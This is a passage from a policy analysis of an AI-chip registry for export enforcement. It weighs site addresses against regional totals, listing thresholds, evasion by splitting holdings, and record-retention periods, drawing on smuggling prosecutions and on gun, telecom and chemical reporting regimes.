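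Discarding site quantities makes shortages much harder to find. Suppose BIS or its local counterpart gets a tip that a data center in region A has sold off 2,000 chips. If the registry lists each site's quantity, an inspector can check the tip in one visit by counting the chips and comparing the total with the registry. If the registry lists only a total of 450,000 chips for region A, inspectors can't check a count at one site against it. They would have to visit all 38 sites, count the chips in some 56,000 eight-chip servers, and add up the results.

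Even a full count might not reveal the missing chips. They are 0.4 percent of the region's total, so small counting errors at the big sites could hide them. Owners could also truck chips from a building that inspectors have finished with to one they have not yet reached. If the count does come out 2,000 short, the prosecutor still won't know which of the 38 possible suspects is missing chips.

An inspector sampling serial numbers from a list for the whole region would need 673 checks for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 2,000 missing chips, and would not know which of the 38 buildings to visit for each check.

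Recording only regions also makes undeclared clusters harder to find. If analysts spot 48 likely buildings in region A and the registry lists 38 sites there without addresses, they know that ten buildings need explaining but can't tell which ones.

### Addresses produced on request

The usual solution is for the registry to record each site's owner, number of chips and region, while the operator keeps the address and must give it to the authority on request. An inspector with a tip about one site can then get its address with a single request and visit. A thief who copies the registry gets no addresses, but can find some of them from the owners' names.

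The United States handles gun records similarly. Federal law forbids a central register of gun owners, so dealers keep the sales records and must answer within 24 hours when federal agents ask about a particular gun. Giving the dealer notice does little harm because the police usually already have the gun and want to know where it came from. But a chip inspector asks about equipment that should still be in the holder's hands, so notice could do more harm.

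Asking a holder for the exact site warns them that inspectors may be coming. As Rehman points out in criticizing the bill's "periodic" audits, a holder who expects inspectors can move incriminating equipment out first, and nuclear inspectors work at short notice for that reason. Under the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements, inspectors already at a site can enter other buildings there with about two hours' notice. An operator with two days' notice could move a small stock of chips. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 2,000 undeclared chips would mean moving 250 servers weighing 33 tonnes, or two truckloads. Emptying a 150,000-chip site would take more than a hundred trucks, so warning matters most at small and mid-sized sites.

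If chips were missing, the operator would use the time to bring in substitutes, such as the dummy servers alleged in the Supermicro case. A registry that lists serial numbers still offers some protection against borrowed chips, because their numbers would be wrong.

The authority can shorten the warning an operator gets by sending inspectors to the region before asking for the address. It can also ask all 38 operators in region A for their addresses and visit one, so that each has only a 1-in-38 chance of being inspected. But the authority would then hold the list of addresses it wanted to avoid collecting, at least until it deleted the list.

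A company could also lie about which site it registered. If it had one declared site and one secret site in region A, it could wait to see which building the inspectors had found and give that address as the declared one. A cryptographic commitment is a fairly simple defense. When the company registers, it combines the address with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can feasibly reverse. It files only the output. When the authority later asks for the address, the company hands over the address and the random number, and officials run the formula again to see whether the result matches. Without the random number, a thief could run every address in the region through the formula until one matched. A commitment stops the company from changing its answer, but it can't prove that the original answer was true.

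If only the operator holds a site's exact address, cryptography can't recover it once the company has vanished. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which re-exports the chips and then disappears. Leaving the address with the operator works best for established cloud companies, which are the least likely to smuggle, and worst for the buyers that enforcement officials most want to find. A registry could reasonably require addresses up front from new companies and accept regions from those with a long record of inspections.

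The CAIS Action Fund describes an arrangement that goes further. Companies would hold the location data themselves and notify the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The government would have almost nothing for a hacker to steal, but it would depend on sellers to report on their own customers. The House text of June 2026 lets the Secretary of Commerce keep a central record, so the government would not have to rely on sellers alone.

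### Coarse figures in chemical and energy reporting

The Chemical Weapons Convention has relied on coarse figures since it took effect in 1997. Member states must declare factories that make certain chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. For the chemicals in Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which industry uses in bulk, a state declares a plant's output as a range instead of an exact figure: 30 to 200 tonnes a year, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or more than 100,000. For the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, it must give actual amounts.

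The declaration gives the factory's output as a range but includes its precise address, which is the reverse of a registry that records regions. Inspectors give 120 hours' notice before they visit a Schedule 3 plant, which is tolerable partly because nobody can move a chemical factory in that time. They particularly aim to confirm that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the output was 2,000 or 3,000 tonnes. The Convention also puts a boundary between ranges at 200 tonnes, the level at which a plant site becomes open to inspection, so inspectors can normally tell from the range whether they may inspect a site.

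Ranges would suit a chip registry less well, because diverted chips show up as a shortfall in the count. Suppose the model registry used ranges of 1,000 to 10,000 chips, 10,000 to 100,000 and more than 100,000, which would put each of its three sizes of site in a different range. A 15,000-chip site could lose 5,000 chips, and a 150,000-chip site almost 50,000, without leaving its declared range. Ranges also make totals uncertain. If two linked data centers each report that a Chinese customer rents less than the limit of about 750 H100s, an official cannot tell whether the customer rents 200 or 1,400 in total.

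Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a Commission regulation of 2024, operators of data centers above a size cutoff report power demand, energy use, water use and other figures to a European Union database each year. They give the data center's name, owner, operator and municipality, but need not give a street address. The Commission publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the Union, and must keep the figures for individual data centers confidential.

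A national total hides a single site well in a country with many. In the model registry's country, all owners except the two largest together hold 700,000 H100e, more than four times the largest site. A small member state with two or three reporting data centers could have region C's problem. The database behind the published totals also contains the individual reports, which matters more in a breach. A hacker who got in would find names and municipalities, and anyone with a data center's name can usually find its street. The EU's approach can inform the public without exposing individual sites, and it suits the database's purpose of tracking energy efficiency, but it would do little to contain a theft of the database.

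### What public maps already reveal

Recording a region instead of an exact site hides a data center's location only if an intruder can't look it up elsewhere. Epoch AI publishes a map of very large AI data centers, built from satellite images, permits and company statements, and commercial directories list the addresses of thousands of ordinary ones. But these sources are far from complete. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected data on 500 systems from public sources and estimated that they covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

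Suppose public maps of the imaginary country show all four of its largest sites and half of the 15,000-chip sites. These 12 sites have 72 percent of the capacity in the registry. Replacing addresses with regions would then protect only the other 88 sites, which have the remaining 28 percent. The change would do little to hinder an enemy planning to destroy the country's computing power, but it would greatly hinder a thief looking for a few racks in a poorly guarded building.

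Recording regions instead of exact addresses protects smaller sites most, but analysts would also miss those addresses most. Analysts can find the giant sites without the registry's help, so vague locations protect those sites least and deprive the authority of the least information. An authority might as well record exact addresses for sites that are already on public maps.

A stolen regional total can also make a public map more accurate. From a satellite photograph of cooling equipment and a substation, an analyst might estimate that region C's big site has between 120,000 and 180,000 chips. The total of 173,000 would rule out the top of that range. It is a much looser guide to the region's 15,000-chip site, because subtracting 150,000 for the big site would leave 23,000 for all five of the others. Someone who has found five large data centers in region C and reads in a stolen registry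 that there are six also knows to look for one more.

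## Leaving small holdings unlisted

If a registry lists a small site by region only, a thief who copies the registry still learns that the site exists and roughly where it is. A listing threshold removes the entry, so neither the thief nor the authority can learn anything from the registry about holders below the threshold. How much the authority's loss of information matters depends on how much of the country's computing capacity small holders have, and on how easily a large holder can pass for several small ones.

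### Thresholds in laws and proposals

Thresholds in laws and proposals on AI chips and data centers range from 16 to about 100,000 H100e. The highest was in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the order's threshold covered clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold was about 101,000 H100s. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would halve that number. In either case, only the four largest sites in the model registry would have had to report.

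*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the order's threshold too high for tracking chips. It suggests 1 megawatt as a starting point for registering data centers, including those that have no AI chips now but could house them later. It equates 1 megawatt with about 1,000 H100s and estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of data centers worldwide are that large. Only about 500 have more than 10 megawatts.

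The European Union requires data centers to report once their installed IT power, which excludes cooling, reaches 500 kilowatts. That is enough to run about 385 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, the rate *Mechanisms* uses elsewhere. The requirement covers data centers of every kind, so many that report will have no AI chips.

The lowest threshold comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Their draft treaty would require governments to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training, which would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations and put runs above 10^22 under supervision.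 By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one.

The draft sets a threshold for memory as well as speed. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, must be declared however slow its chips are. Seventeen 80-gigabyte A100s would have to be declared, although the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with less than a third of the H100's speed.

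The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule capped each recipient at about 1,700 H100s per year. According to Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it also had a reporting threshold for single shipments of about 200. He proposed cutting the yearly cap to 200 for countries where he suspected smuggling, unless the chips had approved security features.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold as written | Approximate H100e | Counted per |
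|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | Cluster |
| US diffusion rule, yearly cap | 26.9 million units of processing performance | 1,700 | Recipient and year |
| Proposed data center registry | 1 megawatt | 1,000 | Site |
| EU data center reporting | 500 kilowatts | 385 | Site |
| US diffusion rule, reporting | 3.2 million units of processing performance | 200 | Shipment |
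| Draft AI treaty | 16 H100e of speed or memory | 16 | Cluster |

A threshold set in kilowatts leaves more computing unlisted every year. *Mechanisms* estimates that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, so 500 kilowatts, which runs 385 H100e today, would run nearly 1,000 H100e with chips two years newer. A threshold set in H100e avoids this problem, but an official applying it must know the model and number of chips in the building, while the electricity bill is enough to apply a threshold in kilowatts.

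### What a threshold removes from the registry

The country in the model registry has 2,100 holders with a total of 1,050,000 H100e, including 2,000 small holders with 25 chips each. A threshold of 1,000 H100e removes 95 percent of the entries and 5 percent of the computing capacity. A threshold of 10,000 H100e reduces the registry to 20 entries and leaves 20 percent of capacity unlisted.

The table below adds two effects, using the earlier examples in which public maps already show 12 of the largest sites and analysts have picked out 130 buildings that look like large data centers.

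| Listing threshold (H100e) | Entries | Capacity unlisted | Addresses a thief could not get from public maps | Buildings analysts must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 | 0% | 2,088 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 88 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20% | 8 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 43% | 0 | 126 |

Setting a threshold of 1,000 chips, instead of listing every holding, would remove 2,000 small holders from the registry, and the authority would lose sight of an average of 25 chips for each. A list of these holders would be useful to a burglar, because 25 H100s are worth about $780,000 at the 2025 price and fit in four servers, which may stand in a university basement with one lock on the door. Analysts would lose nothing, because 25 chips draw about 35 kilowatts with their cooling and would not show up in satellite photographs. If holders had to update their entries every 90 days, as governments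 would under the draft treaty, the threshold would also cut the filings the authority has to check from at least 8,400 a year to about 400.

Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 chips leaves 2,000 more chips unlisted for every entry removed. The analysts can then cross only 20 buildings off their list of 130. Most of the other 110 would be ordinary data centers or legally unlisted sites, which would make an undeclared cluster much harder to find.

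A high threshold also omits the sites that officials most need a registry to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. *Mechanisms* is less optimistic and says a government could hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. On either estimate, a registry of sites with more than 10,000 chips would mostly list places that intelligence agencies could locate without it. An inspector who found an undeclared site with 5,000 chips would have no violation to report, because the site would be below the threshold.

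The invented country makes a threshold of 1,000 chips look better than it might be in practice. None of its holders has between 26 and 1,999 chips, so any threshold in that range gives the same result. A real country would have holders with 60, 300 or 900 chips, and nobody has published a census that shows how many.

The threshold must also be lower than any limit that officials want to check. A registry that omitted customers renting fewer than 1,000 H100e would have no record of a Chinese company that rented 900, which exceeds the BIS limit of about 750. Even a threshold of 100 per customer and site would miss a company that rented 95 at each of eight linked data centers, for a total of 760.

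### Counting by site, owner or shipment

Suppose a company has 20,000 chips in 21 buildings, about 952 in each. Under a per-site threshold of 1,000, it has nothing to register, although it would be the fifth-largest holder in the imaginary country. Under a per-owner threshold of 1,000, it has to register all 20,000.

Lowering a per-site threshold makes it more expensive for an owner to stay under it by splitting chips across sites. To keep N chips below a threshold of T per site, an owner needs slightly more than N / T sites. For 20,000 chips and a threshold of 10,000, three sites are enough. Many companies would have three data centers anyway, so a high threshold can leave out a large holder that never tried to avoid it. With the draft treaty's threshold of 16, the same company would need more than 1,250 sites, each with its own lease, power and maintenance.

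A buyer can evade a threshold counted by owner by spreading its chips across several companies. Burga notes that smugglers can set up shell companies online within days, for as little as a few thousand dollars each. Bringing in 20,000 chips in a year would have taken 12 companies under the diffusion rule's cap of 1,700 chips per recipient, and would take 100 under Burga's proposed cap of 200. At $3,000 a company, the cost would rise from $36,000 to $300,000, which is still trivial next to $500 million worth of chips. Any deterrent would have to come from the work of giving 88 more companies a bank account, an address and a business plausible enough to pass an exporter's checks.

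A per-owner rule can also fill the registry with small sites. A cloud company with 25 chips in each of 100 cities has 2,500 in total and must register. If its entry included every address, a thief who obtained it would have a list of 100 lightly guarded buildings. The registry could instead record the company's total and the number of its sites in each region, with addresses only for sites that are large on their own. Officials would know about the 20,000 chips in the 21 buildings and could ask where they were.

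Shipments are the easiest unit to keep small, and they are often small for ordinary reasons. The two companies facing charges in Singapore allegedly bought 917 servers in 41 transactions. If each server had eight chips, they bought more than 7,000 chips in total, but the average purchase was about 179, below the diffusion rule's 200-chip reporting threshold. Nothing suggests that the buyers chose these sizes to stay below the threshold, but a register of single shipments above 200 chips might have contained few of these purchases. A yearly total per buyer would have added them up.

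The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links join the machines, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Officials could apply this rule without knowing who owns the chips, but they would need to know how the owner uses them, which is hard to tell from outside a building. The draft therefore also forbids splitting a cluster to bring it under the threshold or rotating small stocks among sites to defeat monitoring. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) argues that registration rules should be tighter because holdings below a per-site threshold can be combined for a large training run.

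### The sizes of known diversion cases

Evidence on smuggling gives some idea of how much a registry would miss if it left out holdings below a threshold. Epoch AI has compiled twelve cases of allegedly diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, with the size of each in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Size of case (H100e) | Cases | Total H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 2 | 252,000 | 90% |
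| About 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 1,000 to 6,000 | 6 | 18,200 | 6% |
| Less than 1,000 | 3 | 147 | 0.05% |

The two largest cases are Supermicro, at about 141,000 H100e, and the disputed gap in Megaspeed's stock, at about 111,000. If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the Supermicro case would make up 83 percent of the remaining total. The three smallest cases involve 400, 60 and 6 A100s. On these figures, a threshold of 1,000 would barely weaken enforcement.

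However, the Supermicro figure adds up many orders over many months, and the chips may have gone to many buildings, so it doesn't show the size of any single holding. The pass-through company in that case allegedly could not have housed the servers it bought, so a registry of sites might never have included it. A registry of buyers with more than 1,000 chips delivered in a year would have included the company.

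Large cases are also more likely to be discovered. Epoch describes a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. An order for six chips would not trigger one. Epoch does not know what share of diversion is detected, but assumes between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25. It estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The table omits more than half of that central estimate, and the missing cases may be smaller than the listed ones.

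Press reports support this doubt. Epoch cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, many of them handling dozens of chips a month. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If 70 dealers each sold 40 H100s a month, they would sell 33,600 a year, and two years of sales would equal about a tenth of Epoch's central estimate. The three small cases in the table total 147 chips.

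Those dealers are in China, though, where BIS can't make anyone register, so a threshold matters only for the buyers in other countries who supply them. A per-owner threshold of 1,000 would leave out nearly all of these buyers if there are hundreds of them each sending a few servers, but few of them if a few large pass-through companies do most of the supplying, however small the final sales. Epoch can't tell how much of the dealers' stock came from the large schemes. It assumes in its model that a dealer handles between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, so yearly totals can exceed 1,000 even in a trade made up of small orders.

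### The dispute over small holdings

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues for exempting small-scale computing from many forms of oversight, to protect privacy and avoid the concentration of power that comes with watching everyone's machines. It notes that the Biden administration's export controls and executive order were aimed at industrial-scale computing, and it calls for rules that clearly exclude consumer-scale hardware and chips not meant for AI.

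Scher and colleagues also want to spare consumers. They chose a threshold of 16 H100e partly because very few individuals own that much, and nobody would reach it with a few old gaming consoles. The disagreement is about holders between households and industrial data centers, such as a physics department with 25 chips or a start-up with 500.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose instead that AI chips carry a sealed security processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing. Chips without one would go into an international registry, along with data centers and chip factories, to prevent secret stockpiling. They accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but doubt that this would prevent oversight of the most powerful models. They also expect governments to revise their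 thresholds as technology changes. That is a reason to start with a low threshold, because an authority can raise it quickly by deleting entries, but to lower it, the authority has to find chips it never recorded, perhaps years after their sale. According to *Mechanisms*, missing AI chips are hard to find because they look like other computers from any distance.

How soon an authority would need a lower threshold depends on which risks concern it. *Mechanisms* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year, so a run that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. If a government fears a fixed level of ability, such as help with making a weapon, and considers 1,000 H100e the right threshold today, at that rate it would need a threshold of 16 in less than four years. A government that cares only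 about the most capable current models has less reason to lower its threshold, because whoever has the most chips benefits from the same algorithms and stays ahead. The trend hardly matters for export enforcement, since diverting a chip is illegal whatever it is used to train.

The argument for starting with a low threshold leaves out the risk of a breach. An authority that lists 2,100 holders and later decides that it needed only 100 can delete the other 2,000 entries from its registry, but not from a copy that has already been stolen. Whether to start low therefore depends on whether a breach in the next few years is more likely than a later need to find small holdings, and nobody has good numbers for either.

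Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could lower the threshold in stages, covering data centers of more than 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. In the imaginary country, the first stage would cover 57 percent of capacity with four entries, and the second would cover 80 percent with 20. Inspectors could start with the sites that are easiest to check. Scher and colleagues concede that the delay might give governments more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

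### Staying just under the threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay below it. The best-known example is the American rule that banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Customers soon began splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986. Banks file hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected structuring a year. These are suspicions, so they don't measure how many people stay below the limit, but they show that the behavior is common. *Mechanisms* compares splitting AI computing among small data centers to structuring.

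In France, where many legal duties begin at 50 employees, far more firms report having 49 employees than 50. Some stop hiring to stay below the threshold, and others may underreport. A company planning a data center could at least as easily choose 950 chips instead of 1,050 to avoid a 1,000-chip threshold.

Staying below a threshold isn't proof of a crime. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten. Some depositors wanted to avoid the paperwork. Chip owners might have better reasons, such as fear that the registry will leak. An inspector who treated every 950-chip site as suspect would therefore spend most visits on honest companies.

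American banks must also add up cash deposits made on the same day if they know that the money comes from one person, which is like counting chips by owner. They can do this because they see every deposit, including the small ones. A chip registry with a threshold of 1,000 would have no entry for a holder with 950, so officials could not tell from it whether an unusual number of owners had stopped just below the threshold.

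Chip sellers could do what the banks do. Nvidia, its distributors and the server makers know the size of every order they fill, so they could keep the records of small sales themselves and report any buyer whose orders repeatedly fall just below the threshold. A hacker could then not steal a list of small holders from the government, but could still steal the sellers' records. A buyer who ordered 900 chips from each of three distributors would also look small to each of them.

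## Deleting old records

Besides using a listing threshold to limit how many holders it covers, a registry can use a retention period to limit how far back its information about them goes. The authority can't delete everything after a fixed time, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be at a site today, however long ago they arrived. The registry therefore needs different retention rules for a chip's current and past records.

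### The current entry and the history

The current entry gives a chip's serial number, its present holder and its site or region. The registry must keep it for as long as the chip exists. If the authority deleted entries after a year, it could not tell an honest owner's two-year-old chip from a smuggled one, since neither would be on the list. The authority would want proof that a chip had been scrapped before deleting its entry, because an owner could falsely claim to have scrapped a chip that is now running in Shenzhen. It could then keep only a list of scrapped serial numbers. Without owners or addresses, the list would be of little use to an intruder, but it would still expose a smuggler who put one of the numbers on a dummy chip.

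A chip's history consists of its past owners, transfers and earlier location checks. Prosecutors often need this history, but inspectors who sample serial numbers and analysts who match buildings to entries don't.

Even if old records were deleted quickly, someone who copied the model registry would still get its 100 current sites. Quick deletion would protect the names of former resellers and tenants, the addresses of closed sites, and the dates on which chips failed a check. Smugglers would want this information more than saboteurs would.

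### How fast the history grows

The size of the history depends on how often the registry adds to it as well as on how long it keeps each record:

records held = chips × checks per chip per year × years kept

If the authority checks the location of each of the model registry's one million chips every day and keeps the results for 90 days, it holds 90 million records. If it checks monthly and keeps the results for five years, it holds 60 million, a third fewer, even though it keeps each record about twenty times as long.

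| What the registry stores | Kept for | Records held |
|---|---|---|
| Daily checks | 5 years | 1.8 billion |
| Daily checks | 90 days | 90 million |
| Monthly checks | 5 years | 60 million |
| Monthly checks | 90 days | 3 million |
| Latest check only | Until the next check | 1 million |
| Moves only, if 2% of chips move each year | 5 years | 100,000 |

These counts exaggerate the differences in what a thief would learn. A chip that stays put for 90 days produces 90 nearly identical lines, which reveal little more than one line would. The valuable lines are those that show which chips stopped answering, for how long, and whether anyone reacted.

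A registry can therefore store moves, failed checks, and the date of each chip's last successful check, and discard the rest. If 2 percent of chips move each year, a registry of one million chips would record 20,000 moves annually. The authority could then no longer prove where a particular chip was on a given day two years ago. The frequency of checks still matters, because a daily check narrows a chip's disappearance to one day, while a monthly check narrows it only to a month, during which the chip could have changed hands twice.

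### How long smuggling takes to surface

The effect of deleting old records on enforcement depends on how long violations stay hidden. Officials can trace a violation in the registry as long as they first look for its records within the retention period. If they first looked for records of half of all diversions within a year and of 90 percent within three years, extending the retention period from one year to three would make another 40 percent of diversions traceable. Any further extension could add at most 10 percent.

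Nobody has measured this distribution for AI chips, but American prosecutions give a rough idea of it. The table uses the earliest shipments that prosecutors have dated, most of which are still only alleged.

| Case | First dated shipment | First known intervention | Charge or arrest | Shipment to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 | Unclear | August 2025 | 34 months |
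| Greg Lui, California | 2023 | Unclear | September 2026 | 33 to 45 months |
| Four defendants, Florida | October 2024 | Unclear | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Alan Hsu, Texas | October 2024 | February 2025 | May 2025 | 7 months |
| Supermicro | April 2025 | Unclear | March 2026 | 11 months |

Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, is the most recent defendant. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October over more than $300 million worth of servers. He allegedly shipped them from 2023 to 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling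 Network*. A local prosecutor quoted by KEDT (2025) called his arrest in May the first ever in an AI diversion case.

A registry that deleted records after 90 days would have lost the record of the first shipment by the date of the charge in all five cases. A one-year period would have preserved it in two cases, Hsu's and Supermicro's, and a five-year period in all five. These figures somewhat understate the usefulness of short periods, because investigators start looking for records before they file charges. In the Florida case, a one-year period would have been enough if investigators had started looking about a month before the charge.

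In Hsu's case, a 90-day retention period would have been too short even if investigators had checked the registry on the date of the first known intervention. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he sent chips to Singapore on 25 November 2024 and that Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment in Atlanta 91 days later, on 24 February 2025. The registry would have deleted the record of the November shipment the day before the agents stopped the later one.

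The sample is tiny and biased, mostly in ways that make short retention periods look better. It contains only schemes that officials discovered, and it leaves out cases whose shipments have no public dates, such as the case of nine people indicted in Taiwan in September 2026, which Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* mentions. The slowest discoveries are also missing because they haven't happened yet. A scheme from 2025 that takes three years to surface will not appear until 2028. A five-year period covers every case only because the export controls date from October 2022, so no case can yet be five years old. The Supermicro figure is probably too low, since Epoch AI describes a scheme that grew over time, and the April 2025 shipments are only the earliest that prosecutors have explicitly traced to China.

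Smugglers who ship repeatedly leave some recent records however short the retention period is. If Hsu's deals had been spread evenly over the eight months, a registry that deleted records after 90 days would still have held records of about $60 million of the $160 million on the day of his arrest. Epoch AI points out that much of the value of catching a repeat offender lies in the earlier deals that the arrest exposes. The registry would have deleted most of those records. It would have deleted all of Lui's, because his last alleged shipments were at least 21 months old when prosecutors charged him.

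Neither case would have failed, because the evidence came from other sources. Prosecutors have bank records and emails about Lui, and a packing list that traces 27 servers to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In Hsu's case, The Wire China found a $1.5 million wire transfer on 15 January 2025 in the court documents, which also show that two days later he paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order.

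Records of this kind help much less when investigators have only a chip found in the wrong country than when they have a suspect, because a bank can't look up a buyer by the chip's serial number. A smuggled chip may also run for years before someone reads its label. These are good reasons to treat the first buyer's name as part of the current entry and keep it for the life of the chip, while deleting records of later transfers after a fixed time.

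### What firearm and telephone records show

American gun sales provide the clearest measurement of what is lost when records are deleted sooner. Licensed dealers must ask the FBI to check a buyer's background, and in 2001 the FBI could keep records of approved sales for up to 90 days. The Justice Department proposed destroying them within a day to protect buyers' privacy. *Gun Control* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how that would have affected firearm retrievals, in which the FBI approves a sale, later learns that the buyer was legally barred from owning a gun, and starts the process of getting the weapon back.

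In the first six months of the 90-day policy, the FBI used the retained records to start 235 retrievals. It could not have started 228 of them (97 percent) under next-day destruction. The study also reported the time between approval and reversal, which averaged 34 days, so readers can work out the effect of other retention periods.

| Records kept for | Retrievals still possible | Share of the 235 |
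|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 7 | 3% |
| 10 days | 53 | 23% |
| 30 days | 116 | 49% |
| 60 days | 192 | 82% |
| 80 days | 235 | 100% |

The last row is 100 percent only because the FBI deleted the records after 80 days and could not discover anything later. It made 17 discoveries in days 51 to 60, 25 in days 61 to 70 and 18 in days 71 to 80, so keeping the records longer would probably have produced more.

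The Justice Department objected that the number of guns was small and that it could keep the dealer's identification number for 90 days, so that agents could ask the dealer for the buyer's name. (Most retrievals involved sales that went ahead because the FBI had not finished its check in three business days, and the proposal did not affect those records.) GAO replied that the FBI would still have lost about half of the 228 retrievals. In those cases the FBI had learned something about a buyer, often because he tried to buy a second gun, and had searched its log for his name. It could not have done that if the log held only a dealer's number. A chip registry that deleted buyers' names but kept serial numbers and sellers would have the same problem. Officials could trace a chip they had found, but they couldn't look up what else a suspect had bought.

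Congress favored privacy in a 2004 appropriations law that requires the FBI to destroy records of approved gun purchases within 24 hours. According to a later note on another report in GAO's *Gun Control* series, this makes it harder to identify prohibited buyers.

The FBI discovered its errors in gun checks when a court or police force sent in missing paperwork, which nobody was trying to delay. Chip smugglers work to delay discovery, so the curve for chip cases should rise over months or years instead of weeks.

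Police requests for telephone and internet records give a second curve. A 2006 European Union directive required telecom companies to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, for between six months and two years. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) includes figures from nine member states on how old the data were when authorities requested them in 2008.

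| Age of the data | Fixed telephone | Mobile telephone | Internet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 61% | 70% | 56% | 67% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28% | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 11% | 18% | 12% |
| Over 1 year | 3% | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The evaluation's table gives these figures as 67 percent within three months and 86 percent within six, but its text rounds them up to around 70 and 90 percent.

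The table is weak evidence for a six-month period, because police can't obtain data that a company has already deleted. Of the nine states, only Ireland and Latvia appear in the Commission's list of national laws with periods longer than a year, so the 2 percent in the bottom row may reflect the law more than what police wanted. The table also counts all requests equally, however serious the crime. Member states told the European Commission that older data, though needed less often, could be crucial for organized crime, for complex financial crimes discovered only after several months, and for requests that must go through a foreign court. Chip smuggling usually resembles all three, so the share of chip cases that need records more than a year old is probably well above 2 percent. Three of the five American prosecutions took more than a year to reach a charge.

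Unlike a telephone call, which leaves no trace except its record, a diverted chip still exists and may be found. The privacy objection to keeping records is weaker for chips. Germany's constitutional court held in 2010 that storing telephone data for more than six months would be disproportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014 because it covered practically everyone. A log of which companies owned a server reveals much less about anyone's private life than telephone data does.

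### The chemical facilities whose program had ended

An intrusion in the United States shows how much old data can accumulate. After 2007, chemical plants that held dangerous substances above certain amounts had to report them through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress let the program's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so CISA could no longer require reports or inspect plants, but the database stayed online. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, a hacker got into a network device that gave access to it.

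CISA (2024) wrote to the companies that June to warn them that the intruder might have seen material submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, a plant's file could contain its address, the amount of each chemical it held, its own assessment of its weak points, and the types of fences, locks and alarms it had. The system also held names, birth dates and sometimes passport numbers of people the government had screened for terrorist ties. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people.

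CISA found no evidence that the hacker took any data or got beyond the first device. The agency had encrypted all the data, and the hacker's access did not extend to the keys. Deletion would therefore not have prevented any known harm, and good encryption may have been enough to protect the data. But CISA had to treat the event as a major incident and pay for 18 months of identity protection for people screened since December 2015, because of files it no longer had authority to act on.

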